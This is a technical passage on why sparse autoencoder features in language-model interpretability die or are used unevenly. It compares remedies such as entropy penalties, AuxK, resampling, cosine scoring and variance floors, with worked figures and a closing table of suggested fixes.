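AuxK has the same form but applies only once a feature is dead. Ayonrinde's version can help a feature that still fires occasionally, including one that has recently revived.

At equal sparsity, Mutual Choice and Feature Choice both recovered more loss than TopK. Mutual Choice changed the activation rule as well as adding aux_zipf_loss, so aux_zipf_loss alone may not explain the improvement. Mutual Choice SAEs trained with aux_zipf_loss also had fewer dead features than SAEs trained without it.

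Ayonrinde reports no dead features for Feature Choice at widths of about 6,000, 16 million and 34 million, and lists 7% dead features for a TopK SAE with 16 million features and 64.7% for an Anthropic SAE with 34 million. At about 6,000 features, TopK had no dead features either.

The figures for the two larger sizes are doubtful. The experiments Ayonrinde describes used dictionaries 4 to 32 times the width of GPT-2 small's activations, or at most 24,576 features. With batches of 1,536 tokens, each token would have to activate more than 10,000 features on average for 16 million features to fire even once each. In any case, a rule that makes every feature fire in every batch eliminates dead features by definition, regardless of what the features respond to.

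### Usage and quality come apart

A medical SAE provides more recent evidence on whether frequent features are better. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, studied MAIRA-2, which writes reports on chest X-rays. Their SAE had 16,384 features, with an average of 256 active per token. For nearly every feature, GPT-4o wrote a description from examples, then used it to predict whether the feature would fire on new ones. They measured interpretability by the F1 score of these predictions, which has a maximum of 1.

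Bouzid and colleagues found no correlation between how often a feature fired and its F1 score. One of the clearest features, for an elevated hemidiaphragm (one side of the diaphragm sitting too high), had an F1 of 0.97 and fired on only 159 of 500,000 sampled tokens, or 0.03%. A feature that fired on 99.3% of the tokens scored 0.40, and another that fired on 86.8% scored 0.67.

If every feature in this SAE were used equally often, each would fire on 1.6% of tokens, and the hemidiaphragm feature would fire about 7,800 times in the sample instead of 159. A second feature had the same description, so the concept may occur more often than either feature fires, but most of the added firings would probably still be false positives.

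The lack of correlation is limited evidence because the comparison is mostly among features that GPT-4o couldn't explain. Only 1.8% of the features scored above 0.75, while 46% scored below 0.5, the level of random guessing. The team also accidentally reversed some group sizes when training the SAE, which they think slightly reduced interpretability.

Frequency did matter when Bouzid and colleagues added feature directions to MAIRA-2's activations to change its reports. Among 50 features with F1 above 0.85, the more frequent ones had stronger intended effects (rank correlation 0.40). They suggest that MAIRA-2 has learned frequent concepts better. If so, making a rare feature fire more often in the SAE would not change how well MAIRA-2 has learned the concept.

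Fang and colleagues argue that minimising quantisation error leads to full codebook use, but that full use does not guarantee minimal error. As long as some data vectors lack an exact match, moving an unused code onto one of them lowers the error. The disk examples illustrate how a fully used codebook can still have more error than necessary.

| Codebook's disk compared with the data's | Codes used | Perplexity | Squared error |
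|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 100% | 344.9 | 0.05 |
| Smaller | 99.8% | 250.5 | 0.10 |
| Much smaller | 93.3% | 63.2 | 0.36 |
| Larger | 61.3% | 199.7 | 0.07 |
| Much larger | 45.3% | 151.5 | 0.08 |

The codebook with 99.8% of its codes in use had a higher error than the one with 45.3% in use. The codes in the 99.8% codebook all lay inside the data but too far from its edge. The larger codebooks had many unused codes outside the data but also had some near every data point. Perplexity also ranks this pair in the wrong order. These examples are synthetic and come from image-quantisation research. In the clearest comparison for SAEs, the AEN-SAE on Pythia likewise used its features more evenly than TopK but reconstructed less accurately.

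### Features that ought to fire often

Equal use would be especially damaging to features that carry information relevant at almost every token. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs for GPT-2 small in different ways and found that the two densest features were always the same. One fired more towards the end of the context and was active on about 40% of tokens. The other fired more towards the start and was active on about 35%. A feature for repetition was active on about 20%.

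In a dictionary of 32,768 features with $k = 32$, each feature would fire about 0.1% of the time if all were used equally. Representing the first of these position features would take about 400 separate features firing at that rate.

Sun and colleagues found that the densest features usually come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. SAE activations can't be negative, so a single feature can represent only one side of a direction, and a signal that varies both ways needs two features. Training for longer did not reduce the number of dense features.

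How often a feature activates does not, by itself, reliably indicate what it means. In one late layer of Gemma 2 2B, 40% of the dense features (those that activate often) pointed largely along directions with little direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing some of these directions changed how confident the predictions were.

Other dense features, in middle layers, seemed to track the current topic. Sun and colleagues steered the model's text along 11 pairs of these features and used another language model to judge which feature of the pair each continuation matched. At most 5% of verdicts were unsure when the judge was given examples from the same passage, compared with 53% to 80% when the examples came from other passages. The features may mean different things in different contexts, although the experiment doesn't rule out a general meaning that is hard to describe.

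In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposes changing the sparsity penalty to remove frequent features. A reader objected in a comment that such features might be the axes of a subspace that the model uses on most tokens. If so, splitting them into rarer features could improve interpretability scores while moving the SAE further from the model's own features.

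The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports a result that fits that objection. SAEs trained from different random seeds learned the same dense subspace but different individual features within it, as expected if many sets of axes describe the subspace equally well. A single dense feature therefore need not correspond to a single concept.

Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features they examined, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer ones. Breaking up those mixtures would be an improvement, but an entropy penalty depends only on usage shares, so it pushes equally on a noisy mixture and on a position feature with the same share.

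### Other targets for the penalty

**A skewed target** replaces the uniform distribution with a chosen one, $r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j\log\frac{p_j}{r_j}.$$

The gradient is the same as before with $\log(p_j/r_j)$ in place of $\log p_j$, so a feature's gradient is zero when its ratio of share to target equals that of the other features on that input. The gradient also keeps the factor $\pi_{bj}$, so changing the target does not help silent features with almost no softmax share.

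This approach assumes the trainer knows how skewed usage should be. If the target is too flat, it still splits common concepts and makes rare features fire falsely, though less severely. If it is too steep, common features have to fire where they don't belong, and useful rare features lose firings.

The target distribution must also be achievable. If 1,024 features have shares proportional to 1/rank, the first accounts for 13% of all firings. At an L0 of 16, it would need to fire on 213% of inputs, which is impossible. Ayonrinde's offset of $\beta = 6.8$ lowers this to about 41%.

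A trainer must also choose which feature gets which share of usage. Ranking features by current usage, as Ayonrinde's method does, lets a feature that became common by accident stay common. The trainer could instead assign ranks at random before training, when no feature has a meaning yet, and let each feature learn a concept that suits its rank.

**A usage floor** penalises only features whose share is below a minimum $\varphi$, for example with $\lambda\sum_j\max(0,\varphi-p_j)$. It relies on there being a distinct concept at least that common for every feature to represent. If there isn't one, a feature can still reach the floor by duplicating a small part of what a common feature represents, or by firing where its own concept is absent. The damage to common concepts is limited because each duplicate needs only a small share.

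Even a low floor can be too high for a rare concept. With batches of 1,024 inputs, MinFire sets a floor of about 0.1%, and the hemidiaphragm feature would have to fire three times as often to meet it. Ayonrinde's threshold for dying features is similar but gentler. It varies with rank, and the loss it triggers trains a feature on the remaining error without requiring it to fire in the main reconstruction.

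**A late switch-off** keeps the uniform target but removes the penalty before training ends. This assumes that features need the penalty only until they become useful, after which the reconstruction loss can determine how often each is used. Ayonrinde's fine-tuning stage drops all auxiliary losses, but it doesn't test this assumption because the Feature Choice rule still controls usage.

Switching off the entropy penalty late in training should correct false firings better than it corrects split features. A false firing adds a direction that the input does not contain, so the reconstruction loss penalises it. Copies of one feature that fire on different inputs cause no extra reconstruction error, and neither L1 nor TopK favours merging them. If the entropy penalty has already split a common concept across several features, the split can therefore remain after the penalty is switched off.

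Changing the data avoids some of these problems. *Resurrecting the Salmon* trained SAEs only on medical text, where concepts that are rare in general text appear often, and reports that these SAEs explained up to 20% more variance. Training on a narrower domain gives specialised features more training examples without forcing them to fire on unrelated text. Medical concepts still differ in frequency, so a uniform target would still be wrong in this domain.

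## What else keeps features in use?

A feature that does not fire gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss and often almost none from an entropy penalty. The alternatives differ mainly in whether they give silent features a gradient. Some do so through an extra loss, while others only change training so that fewer features fall silent. MinFire and Ayonrinde's Feature Choice rule avoid the problem by making features fire, while the adaptive elastic net changes only the penalty on features that already fire.

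### Resampling and ghost gradients

Resampling, which works without a gradient, gives dead features new weights at intervals during training. A resampled feature then learns only if its new scores are high enough for it to fire. Gao and colleagues resampled four times per run in the L1 SAEs they trained on GPT-2 small for comparison. These SAEs generally had no more dead features than the TopK ones. For GPT-4, they replaced resampling with an L1 warm-up over the first 5% of training.

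Ghost gradients replaced these occasional restarts with an extra training signal. Anthropic found that this signal greatly improved SAEs for one-layer language models but hardly helped on larger ones, for reasons it did not understand well.

### AuxK: training dead features on the remaining error

AuxK resembles ghost gradients and has lasted longer. On each input, it works as follows:

1. The SAE reconstructs the input as usual, which leaves an error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
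2. From the features that have not fired for some number of tokens, typically 10 million, AuxK takes the ones with the highest scores on this input, typically 512.
3. These dead features alone produce a reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of the error.
4. The loss becomes $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|e-\hat{e}\|_2^2$, usually with $\alpha = 1/32$.

If training treats $e$ as a fixed target, a selected dead feature $j$ gets the gradients

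$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_j} = -2\alpha\,\big(d_j\cdot(e-\hat{e})\big)(x-b_{\text{pre}}), \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial d_j} = -2\alpha\,z_j\,(e-\hat{e}).$$

An active feature's gradients have the same form, with the main reconstruction error in place of $e-\hat{e}$. AuxK therefore trains both a dead feature's decoder direction and its encoder row on the error left by the live features. A usage-entropy penalty does not train the decoder direction.

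The extra loss adds only about 10% to the compute, because the main reconstruction already requires computing every feature's score. Gao and colleagues normalise the AuxK error separately for each token, since the error's size changes during training. They also found that results were not very sensitive to $\alpha$ or to the number of dead features selected. Adam's rescaling probably explains part of this insensitivity, since it cancels most of the effect of $\alpha$ on dead features.

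Gao and colleagues also lowered the small constant in Adam's divisor from the default $10^{-8}$ to $6.25\times10^{-10}$, because gradients averaged over a large batch can be tiny. The same change would help an entropy penalty. In the earlier example of a silent feature with a score gap of 20, it would raise Adam's step from about 1% of its usual size to about 17%.

Based on tests on GPT-2 small with 2 million features and $k = 32$, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the reduction in dead features to AuxK combined with tied initialisation. Tied initialisation starts each encoder row parallel to its decoder direction, so a feature that scores highly on an input already points partly towards that input and can reduce the error as soon as it fires. With either technique, the number of dead features generally fell over training after an early spike.

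Three limits affect how much AuxK can do against usage collapse.

First, the AuxK gradient may not reach every dead feature. The published formula uses the highest scores among the dead features, and some of those scores may be negative. If the code applies ReLU to them, a feature with a negative score on every input still gets no gradient. A trainer can check this by logging how many dead features have a nonzero AuxK gradient.

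A dead feature that gains a useful direction must still score in the top $k$ to fire. If a large shared component keeps the same features' scores far above the rest, AuxK can improve a dead feature's direction without raising its score enough for it to be selected.

Unlike Ayonrinde's aux_zipf_loss, AuxK acts only on features that training has flagged as dead, so the time it takes to flag them matters in short runs. Flagging a feature takes 10 million tokens, which is 76 steps at the batch size of 131,072 tokens that Gao and colleagues used, but more than 2,400 steps at 4,096 tokens per batch.

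### Cosine scoring: fewer deaths without a signal

An ordinary encoder scores feature $i$ by the inner product $\|w_i\|\,\|x_c\|\cos(x_c, w_i)$ plus an offset, where $x_c$ is the activation vector minus the decoder's offset. The score depends on the vector's length as well as its direction. Naihin and Stambler (2026) argue in *Size Doesn't Matter* that this is the wrong measure for most current language models, which rescale the activation vector before each sublayer uses it.

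Vector length matters most under BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across the whole batch. Suppose one token's vector has length 10, another's has length 1, and all encoder rows have length 1. A feature with a cosine of 0.1 to the long vector scores 1.0, while one with a cosine of 0.9 to the short vector scores 0.9. If BatchTopK can keep only one of these activations, it keeps the worse match.

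Naihin and Stambler replace the score with

$$s_i = e^{b}\,\|x_c\|^{a}\cos(x_c,w_i) + b_{\text{enc},i},$$

where training learns the exponent $a$ and the scale $b$. At $a = 0$ the score depends only on direction, apart from the offset, and at $a = 1$ the input's full length counts. In the example, $a = 0.26$, the value learned in the main run, gives the first feature 0.18 and the second 0.9. The exponent can be shared by all features, or each feature can add its own adjustment to a shared value.

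Cosine scoring sends no signal to silent features. To test whether it keeps features from dying, Naihin and Stambler trained SAEs without AuxK on 50 million tokens. The Gemma runs had 9,216 features and a shared exponent, and the Qwen runs had 16,384 features and individual exponents.

| Model and layer | Dead, inner product | Dead, cosine | Gain in explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 54.2% | 0.1% | 3.9 points |
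| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | 68.8% | 0.0% | 5.1 points |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 19 | 60.2% | 0.0% | 6.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 9 | 61.0% | 41.1% | 3.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | 82.8% | 72.4% | 1.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 27 | 78.3% | 28.1% | 7.6 points |

On Gemma, the new score nearly eliminated dead features. On Qwen it helped much less, and with a shared exponent it slightly increased the share of dead features in layer 18, to 85.3%. Reconstruction improved in every row of the table, unlike with the adaptive elastic net on language models.

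In the Gemma results, the Gini coefficient for feature usage fell from 0.88–0.91 with the inner product to 0.65–0.66 with cosine scoring. If these figures include dead features, most of the fall comes from having fewer of them. Among live features alone, the coefficient with the inner product would have been about 0.69–0.76, not far above the cosine figures. So cosine scoring kept more features alive but probably did much less to even out usage among them.

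**Are input norms the cause?** The dead-feature results alone don't show this, because cosine scoring removes both the length of the encoder row, $\|w_i\|$, and most of the effect of the input's length. A further experiment on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B separates the two, using AuxK throughout, 65,536 features and an L0 of 80. AbsTopK is a variant of TopK that ranks scores by absolute size. Probing accuracy is how well the single best feature identifies a labelled concept, such as the language of a text.

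| Selection rule | Score | Dead | Probing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Inner product | 91.7% | 0.731 |
| TopK | Inner product, rows of length 1 | 80.5% | 0.645 |
| TopK | Cosine | 6.1% | 0.802 |
| AbsTopK | Inner product | 92.4% | 0.690 |
| AbsTopK | Inner product, rows of length 1 | 0.0% | 0.668 |
| AbsTopK | Cosine | 6.2% | 0.827 |

When the $k$ active features are chosen separately for each token, the input's length multiplies every feature's inner product equally, so it can change the ranking only through the offsets. The lengths of the encoder rows can change the ranking even without offsets. Naihin and Stambler conclude that row lengths cause feature death, since a few features with long rows are selected on most tokens. They also conclude that input lengths lower probing accuracy.

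The AbsTopK results support the first part of that conclusion well, but the TopK results support it less, because equalising the rows removed only 11 points of the 91.7%. Most of the TopK improvement must come from something else that cosine scoring changes. One candidate is the encoder's gradient, which grows with the input's length under the inner product. Naihin and Stambler found that equalising gradients barely improved probing, but that result does not settle what causes feature death. The evidence therefore points to vector lengths in general as the cause of dead features, and only weakly to input norms in particular.

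These figures also show that AuxK does not always work. With an ordinary score, over 90% of features were dead despite AuxK, compared with 7% in Gao and colleagues' largest SAE. The Qwen runs were much shorter, at 50 million tokens. Gao and colleagues also scaled every activation vector to length 1 before training, which removes most differences in input length without a new encoder.

**An SAE with no dead features can still use its features poorly.** In the main comparison, on 500 million tokens with BatchTopK and AuxK, neither inner-product nor cosine scoring left any features dead, and both SAEs explained 77% of the variance. But probing accuracy was 0.667 with the inner product and 0.813 with cosine scoring. Among the inner-product SAE's features, 55,789 had no counterpart in the cosine SAE, and 86% of their activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors.

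Usage entropy would not detect this problem, because all features could have equal usage shares while most of their firings fell on the same quarter of the tokens. Counting the active features on each token would reveal it.

Cosine scoring can also fail. When each feature had a fully independent exponent in layer 27 of Qwen3-8B, exponents rose for the features that fired more, which raised the score needed for selection. About 43,000 of 65,536 features died within 500 steps. Tying the exponents to a shared value cut the final share of dead features from 83.4% to 0.4%. On Mistral-7B, an initial scale ten times too large killed every feature in one layer. The probing advantage disappeared in the deeper layers of three models that use LayerNorm, an older method of rescaling activations that also subtracts their mean.

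### Penalties on each feature's behaviour

Another approach measures each feature separately over a batch. A variance floor penalises a feature whose activations vary too little between inputs. Evtimova and LeCun (2021), in *Sparse Coding with Multi-layer Decoders using Variance Regularization*, add the term

$$\beta\sum_j\big[\max(0,\,T-\sigma_j)\big]^2,$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of feature $j$'s activation over the batch and $T$ is the minimum. Their purpose was different from preventing usage collapse. An L1 penalty can be cheated by doubling every decoder direction and halving every activation, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged and halves the penalty. Trainers usually prevent this by fixing the length of the decoder directions. The variance floor prevents it without that restriction, which is useful for decoders with several layers.

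The floor does penalize collapse, though. With $T = 0.5$ and activations of 1, every feature in code B meets the floor exactly. In code A, two features always fire and six never fire, so all eight have a standard deviation of 0 and incur the penalty.

For a feature with a small but nonzero deviation, the gradient pushes its activations away from their average, with a total size over a batch of $n$ inputs of

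$$\frac{2\beta\,(T-\sigma_j)}{\sqrt{n-1}}.$$

The gradient of a variance floor does not vanish as $\sigma_j$ approaches zero. The floor can therefore act on a collapsed set of features with equal shares, where an entropy penalty calculated from activations has no gradient. However, if a feature is exactly zero throughout the batch, ReLU or TopK still blocks the gradient.

Evtimova and LeCun's image models avoid that block because an iterative algorithm finds the codes, and an encoder then learns to predict them. Each iteration applies the reconstruction gradient to every feature before setting small values to zero, so a silent feature can switch on whenever $d_j\cdot r$ exceeds the L1 weight. Silent features get this signal from the iterative algorithm, so an ordinary SAE with a variance floor would not have it.

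Oursland's decoder-free autoencoder uses a stronger version, which subtracts the logarithm of each unit's variance from the loss, so the penalty grows without limit as the variance approaches zero. In tests on handwritten digits with 64 units, all 64 were dead without the term and none were dead with it. This was almost guaranteed, because Oursland counts a unit as dead when its variance is below 0.01, and the penalty raises that variance.

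The surviving units were largely redundant. The sum of squared correlations between different units was 1,875 out of a possible 4,032, or a typical correlation of about 0.68. Adding a penalty on correlations reduced the sum to 29 and the typical correlation to about 0.08. Each input still activated about 17 of the 64 units, a much denser code than in a language-model SAE.

**Hoyer density** measures whether a feature's activation is concentrated on a few inputs. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, penalise

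$$\frac{\|z_i-b_i\|_1/\|z_i-b_i\|_2-1}{\sqrt{n}-1},$$

where $z_i$ now lists feature $i$'s activations on the $n$ inputs in a batch and $b_i$ is a learned offset. The value is 0 if only one entry differs from the offset and 1 if all entries differ from it equally. Multiplying the activations and the offset by a constant changes nothing, so the penalty does not cause the shrinkage that L1 does.

| One feature's activations on four inputs | Standard deviation | Hoyer density with an offset of 0 |
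|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Undefined |

The offset makes Hoyer density harder to use against collapse. In the fourth row, an offset of 1 turns the activations into 0, 0, 0, 1, and the density falls from 0.89 to 0. A feature can therefore satisfy the penalty while firing on every input, as long as it usually fires at the same level.

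Dooms and colleagues apply the entropy penalty to bilinear autoencoders, whose features are quadratic functions of the input with no ReLU or TopK. Because there is no cut-off to block the gradient, a weak feature can keep learning. In a TopK SAE, the penalty would still give no gradient to silent features.

Usage entropy depends on each feature's share of total use, so one feature's share can rise only if another's falls. Variance floors and Hoyer density set a condition for each feature separately and do not require equal use. A position feature that fires on 40% of tokens with varying strength easily passes a variance floor, but an entropy penalty would push its share down.

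Variance floors work less well for rare features. A feature active on 0.1% of inputs needs an activation of about 16 each time it fires to reach a standard deviation of 0.5. Rare features would need a lower floor, with variance estimated over many batches.

### When an entropy term adds something

An entropy term is most useful when the features are alive but a small group of them accounts for too many of the firings. AuxK acts only on dead features, whereas the entropy gradient is strongest for features whose scores are already close to those of the active ones. The TopK SAE that Chaudhry and colleagues trained on Pythia 70M may be such a case, because most of its features were alive but its usage was concentrated.

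A small perturbation can change which features fire in such an SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) set one active feature to zero and recorded which features the next layer's SAE selected. The selection changed in 74% to 89% of cases across five public pairs of TopK SAEs, and in 92% for SAEs that Li trained with an auxiliary loss. Many features must therefore lie just below the cut-off, where a modest entropy gradient could cause them to be selected. It could just as easily displace features that should be selected, which is a reason to start with a small coefficient.

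If most features in the dictionary are already dead, centring and AuxK should be tried before an entropy term. The table lists a suggested first remedy for each symptom. Nobody appears to have compared these remedies on the same SAE.

| Symptom | First remedy | Reason or caution |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same features fire on every input from the start, and the data have a large mean | Subtract the mean | The mean fixes the ranking of the scores |
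| Many features remain dead after centring, and a few principal components hold most of the variance | Rescale the components to equal variance | Most features' scores barely vary between inputs |
| Features die while the L1 weight or learning rate is rising | Lower the learning rate or lengthen the L1 warm-up | Features need time to learn a useful direction |
| Many features are dead, but the live ones have low overlap and an effective number far above L0 | AuxK with tied initialisation | An entropy term barely reaches dead features |
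| Many features stay dead despite AuxK, and a few encoder rows are much longer than the rest | Cosine scoring | Equal row lengths alone may not be enough |
| Most firings fall on tokens with long activation vectors | Scale inputs to length 1, or use cosine scoring | Usage entropy can look healthy |
| A few features are dense, and the rest are well spread | No change | The dense features may reflect the model under study |
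| Usage is even, but many features are strongly correlated | A penalty on correlations | An entropy term can reward copies |
| Most features are alive, but a small group without a clear role holds most firings | A small entropy coefficient | AuxK does not act on live features |
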